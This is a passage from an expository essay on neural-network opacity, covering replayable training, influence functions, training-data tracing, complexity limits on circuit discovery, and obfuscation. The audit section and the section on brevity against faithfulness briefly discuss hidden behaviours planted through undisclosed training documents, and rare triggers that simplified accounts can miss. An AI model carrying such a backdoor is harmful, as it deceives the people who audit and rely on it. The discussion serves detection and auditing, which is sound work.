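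Another response is to allow only simple mappings. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in any group of the network's units, but found it after rotating the activations. A linear mapping was therefore flexible enough to find this algorithm, but not so flexible that it could find any algorithm whatsoever. However, nobody has shown that networks must store their variables linearly, and some small recurrent networks do not. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and recommend judging case by case. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. If only simple mappings are allowed, a network might also have no algorithm. It would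 then be functionally opaque permanently, because there would be no short set of rules to discover.

Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several different tests. Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about a network's mechanisms on five dimensions, but they list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem. Combining tests helps. Interchange interventions can rule out readings that are merely consistent, and testing with new names exposed the flexible mapping that had passed those interventions. This approach removes functional opacity gradually, by eliminating candidate algorithms, and isn't guaranteed to leave only one.

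The most promising response, which Geiger and colleagues favour, is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. The best explanation may then be an algorithm that the network follows imperfectly. If a simple algorithm fits a network except on a few inputs, a longer one could include those exceptions as rules, but they would then no longer count as mistakes. Similarly, the Windows result of `sum_to`, 705,082,704, is wrong if the program adds whole numbers, but not if it adds whole numbers that wrap round after 32 bits. The programmer's intention decides which description of `sum_to` is right. No one intended a network to use any particular method, so researchers have to judge descriptions by how well they predict what it will do next.

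For this purpose, the explanation must predict both the network's outputs and what happens when someone changes its internal states. If two algorithms agree on every input and every such change, a person who knows either one can answer any practical question about how the network will behave. Knowing either one could therefore remove functional opacity, even if the network had no single algorithm to be known.

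## Knowing how training produced the weights

Someone who knows that a network adds numbers by turning them into angles may still wonder why training arrived at that method. Training is itself a run of a program, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write their own version of that program. It is harder to know what happened when the program ran and why that led to these particular weights.

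### What fixes the outcome

In 2026 the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, in such a way that outsiders could repeat any step and get exactly the same numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe what they had to control:

1. The starting weights came from a single seed, the number 42. Different kinds of chip normally draw different random numbers from the same seed, so the team computed each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.
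2. The data consisted of 332 million documents, mostly web pages. Training used about nine tenths of them, each once.
3. The seed also determined the order of the documents. The program joined them end to end and cut the text into windows of 4,096 tokens. For most of the run it changed the weights once per batch of 1,152 windows. Ordinary software may put the windows in a different order if the number of GPUs changes.
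4. The arithmetic had to match to the last bit. Apart from the order of additions, chips differ in whether they round once or twice when they compute a × b + c, and in whether they treat numbers very close to zero as zero.
5. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which started from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model. An exact restart also needs the position in the data and the running averages that the learning algorithm keeps for each weight. The program skipped ten of the 80,957 steps after two batches called for unusually large changes.

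### Søgaard on the order of the data

Søgaard calls a network *training-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. He attributes this to the network learning from one small batch after another, with a result that depends on their order, whereas he traced the difficulty of explaining its outputs to its size. Size alone does not make a system training-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier may cover a million words, but each of its numbers comes from a simple count. The classifier records 6% for "superb" because 6 in 100 favourable reviews contain the word, whatever order one reads them in.

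His example is a network with two weights. Millions of training examples may have changed each weight, some of them several times, and usually nobody records the order. A small calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose a model predicts wx + b, and w and b both start at 0. In example 1, x is 1 and the right answer is 1. In example 2, x is 2 and the right answer is 0. After each example, the learning rule changes b by 0.2 times the error, and w by 0.2 times the error times x, in the direction that reduces the error.

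| Order of the examples | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | w = 0.2, b = 0.2 | w = −0.04, b = 0.08 |
| 2, then 1 | w = 0, b = 0 | w = 0.2, b = 0.2 |

In one order, the model learns that the answer decreases slightly as x increases, and in the other, that the answer increases. Anyone can try both orders of two examples, but twenty examples have about 2.4 billion billion orders, which is too many to try.

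Søgaard makes an exception for algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the same result whatever the order of the training examples. If training repeated these two examples many times, w would approach −1 and b would approach 2 in either order, because only those values fit both examples. A large network has many good solutions, and its training isn't guaranteed to reach the same one when the order changes.

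He classifies training-opacity as a kind of functional opacity, but his example doesn't fit that label well. The learning rule is known, but the two weights are hard to account for, mainly because nobody stored the order, which is a gap in the record of a run. With the order stored, the table explains the two-step run completely. After two million steps, a reader would lose track of even two weights, so the length of training also matters, though the number of weights may not.

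### Replaying the run

Outsiders cannot replay the training of most leading models. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Data Trail* that the major developers keep their data and training processes secret, and that finished weights contain no links back to the data. Even fully open models such as OLMo, Pythia, Apertus and Marin do not allow exact replay, according to Donaghy and colleagues. Anyone with enough computers could follow the published recipe, but would get slightly different weights because of rounding.

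Small rounding differences during training can have large effects. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), they made reruns of one configuration with the same seed differ in loss by up to about 0.02 when training was stable. In less stable runs, they could determine whether training stalled. Developers generally cannot replay a training run exactly afterwards. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) explains that exact replay needs controls and checkpoints that conventional training does not provide.

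Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a *hash* of the model for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the model changes. To check a step, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, adds up the results in the original order and compares the resulting hash with the published one. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The team made the same comparison when it restarted training, since each new segment repeated some steps of the previous one. Training took 27.8 days, and a single GPU of the same kind would need about 3.7 years to repeat it, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check individual steps.

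The auditors would need to check every step, because a few undisclosed documents in an unchecked step could plant a hidden behaviour. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test of spot checks on a run divided into 20 units, one of which an attacker had faked. The auditor drew three units at random after the attacker had committed to the records, and the fake was among them, but a draw of three would catch a single fake only 15% of the time. All 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, matched bit for bit when replayed.

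*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility for large models a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. Open-1B supports this, although it is far smaller than the leading models and its training ran about five times slower than it would have with ordinary software. Partly because of this slowdown, the team used a tenth as much text as the developers of the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scores lower than that model on most benchmarks. ByteDance's engineers made training repeatable with almost no overhead, but they replay it on GPUs of the same kind, while Gensyn wanted identical results on different kinds of chip.

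An auditor can be certain which 300 million or so documents the model was trained on, but not what it learned from any of them. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit does not remove a model's biases but makes the auditor certain which ones may be present, and that second claim is too strong.

### Estimating the influence of one document

One way to find out what a document contributed is to train the model again without it and compare the results. For Open-1B, doing this for each document in turn would take the same 48 GPUs more than 20 million years. *Influence functions* estimate the answer without retraining:

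```
I(z, z') = ∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

Here z is a training example and z' is the output to be explained. ∇L(z) lists how steeply the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇L(z') does the same for z'. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of curvatures, which describe how quickly the slopes of the loss over the whole training set change as the weights change. Dividing the slopes for z by the curvature gives how far the weights would move if z were removed from training, and multiplying that movement by the slopes for z' gives the change in the loss on z'.

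With a single weight, the influence formula is the product of two slopes divided by a curvature. Suppose a model learns one number, w, and always predicts it. Its loss is half the squared error. It trains on 100 numbers that average 5, so w becomes 5. One of the 100 is a 9, and we want to estimate how much it helped the model predict a 6. The slope of the loss at w = 5 is 5 − 9 = −4 for the 9 and 5 − 6 = −1 for the 6, and the curvature is 1. The influence is 4, or 0.04 after dividing by the 100 examples. Removing the 9 lowers the average to 4.96 and raises the loss on the 6 from 0.500 to 0.541. This increase of 0.041 is very close to the estimate.

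For a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. The methods in use differ mainly in how they avoid it:

- GradSim ignores curvature and scores a document by how closely its slopes resemble those of the output.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from the slopes themselves.
- K-FAC treats each layer separately and splits its table into two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.
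- TracIn does without H and adds up the products of the slopes at several checkpoints, so it follows the course of training more closely.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with networks. Barez and colleagues describe a version that drops this assumption, but it instead estimates how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly more while the model stayed close to its present weights and predictions. Leaving out one document at a time can also be misleading. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all ten together.

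In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The most influential training text was about a singer's career and shared no wording with the passage, but it alternated English sentences with Chinese translations. Text of this kind plausibly taught the model to translate, though the example does not confirm this by retraining a model.

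Early tests of influence functions on facts were discouraging. In 2025 Ruis and colleagues found that the 500 most influential documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases, and Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary word-matching search was better at retrieving documents that state a fact. These results are ambiguous, because a document that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from.

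Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, resolved much of this ambiguity by retraining. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing words like "himself" and "herself". They checked that only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", then tested whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the model's size and the kind of property.

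Their largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Checks of this kind take a lot of compute even at small scale. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) applied it to 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing a reply of about 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

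The tool is fast because it sorts every position in the training text in advance by what follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. The endings of "banana" sort as *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. The string "nab" would belong between *na* and *nana*, and the longest opening part of it that occurs in "banana", which is "na", must be the start of one of these two neighbours. One lookup therefore finds the longest match from any point in a reply. OLMoTrace then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, roughly one for every 20 tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

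In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. This does not show that the model learned the phrase there, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the output.

The tool can also miss a source that a person would recognise. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match in two, and in passages longer than about 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. When a model combines many sources, the matches may have little to do with the part that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning and about 1% in the decision.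 Some of this gap may be due to decisions being short, but the matches still explain little about why the model judged as it did.

### Can anyone foresee what training will find?

*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more generally that researchers can explain why they chose a network's architecture and loss function, but cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find, and that they understand the solution only afterwards. The paper calls this "essential opacity" and attributes it to the structure of optimisation, not just to technical complexity.

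Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, support part of this. They point out that researchers with the code, data and settings still struggle to anticipate how training will go. One reason is that each change to a weight depends on all the other weights and then affects their next changes. Another is that training can be sensitive to tiny changes in the data. In one experiment they cite, changing a single training image by an amount too small to see reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Because this feedback and sensitivity are part of how networks learn, they suggest that some sources of the opacity may be irreducible.

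Other researchers expect theory to explain training eventually. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (2025), Cohen starts from the premise that existing theory cannot explain even the simplest training algorithm. On a bowl-shaped loss with a curvature of 11, a step size of 0.2 moves a weight from 1 away from its best value to 1.2 away on the other side, and each further step moves it farther away. Yet networks often train successfully on the edge of this instability. Cohen thinks a different kind of theory can explain why, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is emerging. For some simplified networks, *Never Saddle Down for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) already relates the choice of training algorithm to the kind of solution it tends to reach.

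The word "essential" is therefore too strong. In small networks trained on modular addition, the type of attention largely determined whether the clock or the pizza pattern appeared. Researchers discovered this by training many networks, but someone who knows it can now make a good guess about the next one. A result that nobody could foresee can also be understood later, as the paper allows. Its argument is much stronger as a description of today's large models, since nobody can predict from the settings which algorithms such a model will learn.

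### What a better record would remove

If every model had a record like Gensyn's, outsiders could find out which documents the developer used and in what order, and whether the published recipe produced the weights. Such a record would also remove the opacity of a two-weight network with a short training history, because someone could write out every step.

With the training record of a large model, researchers could delete a suspect document, restart from the last checkpoint before it and compare the two finished models. But training is so sensitive that deleting a harmless document might also have changed the answer. To learn whether the document's content mattered, they would have to repeat the comparison with other seeds and other deletions, and the record of one run doesn't contain those results. Even if the document did matter, they would still have to work out how thousands of small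 weight changes turned its text into part of an algorithm.

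## Which kinds of opacity can be removed in principle

Nobody can yet explain how one document became part of a large model's algorithm, or even state that algorithm in full. Whether anybody could do so in principle depends on what "in principle" allows. If it allows unlimited time, a person could check every intermediate total in a billion additions. If it allows better tools, the same person might finish in an afternoon. If it allows a mind unlike ours, that mind might take in 70 billion weights as easily as we take in the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network, but the weights would still be opaque to us.

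Whether a process is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, depends on the agent's nature, and the limit for humans can move. Zednik notes that techniques for using time and computing power more efficiently make fewer things impossible for people.

### Opaque to us or opaque to anyone

In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke add a stronger grade of opacity to the two that Humphreys defined. A process is *fundamentally opaque* if no agent of any kind ever knows all the relevant facts about it.

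They also reword essential opacity, defining it by what an agent never knows instead of what the agent cannot know. This is too broad, because `sum_to` would then count as essentially opaque to someone who could understand it in a minute but never looks at it. Humphreys's own wording avoids this problem because it requires that the agent be unable to know.

To decide whether something is fundamentally opaque, Boge and Grünke imagine a version of Laplace's demon, a being that knows a program's starting conditions and computes vastly faster than any human. The simulation software for the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has about a million lines of code, which may become 100 million once compiled. The demon could review all of it, though no physicist could. It could also follow a neural network, since the code and weights determine every step. Boge and Grünke conclude that the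 opacity of both is contingent on the agent. Their candidate for fundamental opacity is a particle's velocity in Bohmian versions of quantum theory, which is precise but which no conceivable experiment could reveal. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge adds that all three grades can occur without AI.

As Creel argued about tracing, one can follow every step without knowing the algorithm. The demon would also have to find a higher-level description of the network. It could do this by brute force, writing out every description up to some length and testing each one against the network's outputs and against changes to its internal states. Several descriptions might pass, but any one of them would be enough to predict the network. So the conclusion holds, though the demon needs more than the patience to "bite through" the steps. It also has to be able to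 tell us what it found, and its description may be far too long for a person to understand.

Greif treats transparency as a matter of degree that depends on what an agent can take in and wants to know. On this view, people often have no reason to remove all of a model's opacity. A forecaster may not care how a weather model rounds its numbers, as long as the rounding does not affect the forecast.

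*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether experts could obtain it. Opacity is *shallow* when the people a system judges do not know the reasons for its decisions but the institution that runs it could find out. CK was partly in this position when the credit agency cited trade secrecy. Opacity is *standard* when the experts do not know either, and *deep* when it is impossible for them to find out.

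Müller's example of deep opacity is a set of data. A column of nationalities reveals little about most people in an anonymous survey, but it may identify the only Icelander in a village. Nobody can foresee what the column will reveal when it is analysed with future methods or combined with other data. This gives no reason to think that a network's algorithm is beyond discovery. Müller describes an exception even for data. *Differential privacy* adds enough random noise to a database's answers to limit what can be inferred about any one person, whatever the method.

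### Rice's theorem

Some limits come from mathematics and would bind any agent that works by following a method. The most general is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It rules out any method that decides, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which all such functions have or none do.)

No method can determine whether any given program returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P, discards the result and then returns the sum. The second program returns the sum if P stops, and nothing if P runs for ever. A method that could recognise every program that returns the sum could therefore also be used to determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

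The theorem is about a method that works for all programs, so a reader can still understand a particular program and easily see, for example, that `sum_to` adds. The theorem also concerns only a program's input-output function. Whether a program contains a loop is a property of its text, and a simple search can settle it.

Turing's result does not apply to a fixed network. One pass through the network takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so it always stops, and there are finitely many possible inputs. Anyone could, in principle, answer every question about its input-output function by trying every input. For a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that means 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, a number with 237 digits. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Real computers have limited memory, but if someone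 connected the model to an unlimited memory and let it run indefinitely, the system might be able to carry out any program, and Turing's result would then apply.

### Questions that are hard to answer about a network

Trying every input is infeasible, so it matters whether there are shortcuts. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about a single decision by a decision tree, a perceptron or a network with hidden layers, where all the inputs are yes-or-no features.

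Suppose a perceptron gives a loan applicant 3 points for having a job, 2 for savings and 1 for a settled address, and approves anyone with at least 4. An applicant with savings and a settled address has 3 points and is refused, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision is getting a job. Having both a job and savings guarantees approval whatever the address, but neither does so alone. The perceptron approves three of the four possible kinds of applicant who have a job.

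| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle it by themselves? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that share these features get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

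"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no fast method works in every case, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are false. The best known is that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder still, and would probably stay hard even with a device that solved NP-complete problems instantly.

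The perceptron's smallest change is easy to find because each feature has a fixed effect. One can rank the possible changes by how many points they add and make the largest ones first. In a network, the effect of one change may depend on all the others, and with 100 features there are about 17 trillion ways to change ten of them.

The proofs rely partly on the fact that any logic circuit can be converted into a network of `max(0, ...)` units without growing much. Someone can therefore build a logical puzzle into the weights, so that explaining the network's decision requires solving the puzzle. This also limits attempts to make networks readable by translating them. If a fast method could turn every network into an equivalent decision tree, one could find the smallest change quickly by searching the tree, which would imply that P equals NP.

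Finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, as Barceló and colleagues proved under a less familiar assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case results, and a network trained to assess loans need not contain a puzzle. They also don't define interpretability by computational difficulty, and their table shows why that would be a mistake. Someone can know an algorithm perfectly and still find some questions about its outputs hard to answer. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard even for decision trees, yet people can easily read a small tree. Exact counting is as hard for a perceptron as for a network, although good estimates are quick to compute only for the perceptron.

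### Finding circuits

Questions about a network's parts bear more directly on structural transparency. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits in networks made of layers of ordinary units. Transformers also contain such layers.

Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of finding a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This problem is NP-complete, and it becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Limiting the network's depth does not remove the difficulty. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help either, because they also ruled out five kinds of approximation. Counting the circuits is hard too, so researchers cannot easily work out how likely a search is to find one. Many problems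 of choosing which units to delete or overwrite to change an output are similarly hard.

A more modest aim, finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one unit known to be necessary. Researchers can find one by deleting units one at a time, in any order. The whole network gives the right output and a network with everything deleted does not, so some deletion must break it. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, and the deleted unit is the one known to be necessary. For a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 runs. The circuit may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful.

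Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit discovery methods succeed partly because they solve this easier problem. These methods remove any component whose removal makes little difference. They finish quickly, so they are unlikely to be solving the hard problems in general. That would explain why some circuits match a network on the examples used to find them but fail on others.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that, with one common method, the circuit found for a behaviour can change markedly when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts that define it. The paper offers a guarantee that the circuit will stay the same if the set of examples changes by a limited amount. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also seeks provable guarantees in place of rules of thumb. Such guarantees cover a stated range of changes, but they do not make the smallest circuit easier to find.

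Trained networks might have internal structure that makes them easier to analyze than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. NP-complete problems may still be solvable in practice, because researchers can translate them into a standard logical form and use software, developed over decades, that often works well on problems in that form.

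On standard assumptions, the hardness results rule out a fast procedure that is certain to find the best circuit in every network, but researchers can still learn a network's algorithm without one. Nanda and colleagues, for example, recovered the rule for addition on a circle without proving that they had found the smallest possible circuit.

### Why most functions have no short description

A more basic worry is that there may be no short description to find. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so the number of descriptions with at most k bits is

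```
1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k = 2^(k+1) - 1
```

which is less than 2^(k+1). A yes-or-no function of ten yes-or-no inputs has a table of 1,024 answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can have a description of 1,000 bits or less. That is under one in eight million, although 1,000 bits is hardly shorter than the table itself. For nearly all functions, the table is about the best description there is.

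No large network computes a function of that kind, because its weights could not store the table. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly the size of one arbitrary table for 40 yes-or-no inputs, and real models take thousands of inputs. The weights are therefore already a highly compressed description of what the model does. It is an open question whether they can be compressed further, into something a person could read.

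The counting argument applies to the weights as well. A 500-page book contains perhaps eight million bits, so almost no file of a trillion random bits has a book-length description. But trained weights are not chosen at random. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained on 30% of the pairs and then got nearly all the others right. If the table of answers had been arbitrary, the training pairs would not have helped with the rest, and the network would have been right about once in 113 tries. A network that succeeds on new cases must have picked up some regularity, which can be used to write a shorter description.

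*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a similar reason for optimism. Networks have to perform complex tasks with a limited number of weights and nonlinear steps, which plausibly pushes them towards organised solutions. The paper argues that people can fully reverse-engineer networks, with effort comparable to what understanding biological networks takes. It acknowledges that most of the evidence at the time came from small or toy models.

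Success on new cases shows that there are some regularities, but there may be a great many of them. A language model that can supply a million unrelated dates has to store something for each one, and no summary can replace that list. An accurate description of such a model might consist of a few general rules and a very long list of individual facts.

A short description can also be useless for understanding a network. The adding network's training program, settings and random seed would fit on a few pages and determine every weight. Those pages are an excellent description by the standard of the counting argument, but nobody could tell from them that the network places numbers on a circle.

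### Readable code that hides how it works

Cryptographers have studied whether programmers can deliberately make code impossible to understand. An *obfuscator* is a program that rewrites other programs to make them unintelligible without changing what they do. Readers can inspect all of the rewritten code, so it is a good test of how much access to code helps them understand a program.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, that no obfuscator can turn every program into a *virtual black box*. This very strong standard requires that the obfuscated code reveal nothing one could not learn by feeding the program inputs and looking at its outputs.

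The proof uses a pair of contrived programs. The first returns a secret reply when given a secret password, and returns 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as its input and returns 1 if that program gives the secret reply to the secret password. Anyone who has the code of both, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled it, can run the second on the first, get 1, and so learn that the first does not always return 0. Someone who can only send inputs would almost never guess a long password, and so could not learn this.

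Barak and colleagues extended the result to some very restricted programs, including shallow circuits made of threshold units much like perceptrons. But their proof shows only that some programs must leak some information, not that readers can understand ordinary programs after obfuscation.

A weaker standard, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, turned out to be more promising. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell which of them the obfuscated code came from. The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n would qualify if they were written as circuits for numbers of a fixed width and padded to the same size. A reader could still run the obfuscated code, notice that it adds, and inspect every gate, but could not work out which method the programmer had used.

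Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build such an obfuscator for all circuits of feasible size. Earlier constructions had relied on new mathematical assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. In a later survey, Jain and colleagues describe a construction that needs only three, all of them well studied and widely believed:

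- It is hard to solve large systems of linear equations when a small fraction of them contain random errors.
- Certain problems about elliptic curves are hard.
- There is a very simple way to stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each new bit depending on only a few of the old ones.

None of the three has been proved, and proving any of them would also show that P does not equal NP. A large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problems, so this construction would not be secure against one.

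Any logic circuit can be turned into a network, so if the assumptions hold, someone could obfuscate a program, convert the result into weights and publish them. Everyone could then read every weight, but no feasible analysis, including any practical interpretability method, would reveal which of two equally large programs the developer had started from. The resulting network might be far too large to use.

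Even this opacity would not be fundamental, because with unlimited time Laplace's demon could obfuscate every candidate program with every possible set of random choices and see which ones produced the published code. The secret also may not be the network's own algorithm, since the scrambled code follows a long and convoluted procedure and the original loop may be only part of the code's history.

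Ordinary training also differs from obfuscation because it does not select weights for being hard to read. The construction shows that access to every part of a system does not guarantee an understanding of how it works, but it is not evidence that today's networks contain anything hidden in this way.

### Brevity against faithfulness

A common reply to all these limits is that people do not need a complete account. An engineer can predict how a bridge will behave without tracking its atoms, and a simplified description of a network may be just as useful. Søgaard develops this idea by comparing explanations with summaries. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a one-page summary. Accounts of a network usually involve the same trade-off between brevity and faithfulness.

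He proposes to choose the account that minimises a weighted sum:

```
cost = disagreement with the network + λ × length of the account
```

The user chooses a number λ, which sets how heavily an account is penalized for its length. Suppose there are three accounts of a network that assesses loan applications. One has 1,000 rules and always agrees with the network, another has 20 rules and disagrees with it on 3% of applicants, and the third has three rules and disagrees on 15%.

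| Account | Cost with λ = 0.00001 | Cost with λ = 0.001 | Cost with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rules | **0.01** | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 20 rules | 0.03 | **0.05** | 0.23 |
| 3 rules | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.18** |

An auditor with a computer might use the smallest λ and accept all 1,000 rules, while a customer with five minutes would be better served by three rules. Søgaard notes that existing methods tend not to strike a useful balance between simplicity and reliability. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Maps that highlight the important parts of an image are easy to grasp but often unreliable.

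The formula makes the choice explicit, which is better than asking only whether an explanation is right or wrong. But if disagreement means the share of typical inputs on which the account fails, an account can score almost perfectly while omitting a hidden behaviour that one rare phrase triggers. Someone who suspects sabotage cares about exactly the inputs that trigger such behaviour, but cannot give them extra weight without knowing which they are.

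An account can also match a network's outputs but be wrong about how the network produces them. Søgaard mentions training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may use 20 simple rules that the large one never follows. To provide functional transparency, a simplified account must also pass tests that change the network's internal states.

### For whom, and at what cost

Run opacity is the easiest kind to prevent, because an operator can record what is needed to replay the run. The record has to cover low-level software details, since, as Boge points out, machine-learning libraries compute many mathematical functions only approximately, by methods that users normally cannot see.

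Run opacity can be the hardest kind to remove when there is no record of the run. If only the output 1 survives from a run of the exclusive-or network, the input may have been 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Studying the weights cannot show which it was, because the network gives the same output for both. Better tools may someday explain a model from its saved weights, but they cannot in general recover a deleted prompt.

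Functional opacity has no such barrier. The weights of a saved network contain everything that determines its behaviour, Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and a powerful enough agent could search exhaustively for its algorithm. People can remove the opacity only if the network has an accurate description short enough for them to understand. The small networks that add numbers have one. Nobody knows whether large language models do, and the most likely outcome is that readable rules will explain parts of their behaviour and leave the rest unexplained. A full description that only another AI system could follow would remove the opacity for that system but not for the people who rely on it.

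Structural opacity will probably last longest, because a simplification that is good enough for prediction may leave out details that a repair affects. An engineer who wants to delete one unit can test the consequences on any number of inputs, but guaranteeing the result for all inputs runs into the hard problems above. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is still feasible to check whether an output stays the same whichever units are removed from a chosen group, provided that the group is small. For one input, a group of 20 units gives about a million combinations to try, which a computer can manage easily if the network is small, but a group of 100 gives more than 10³⁰.
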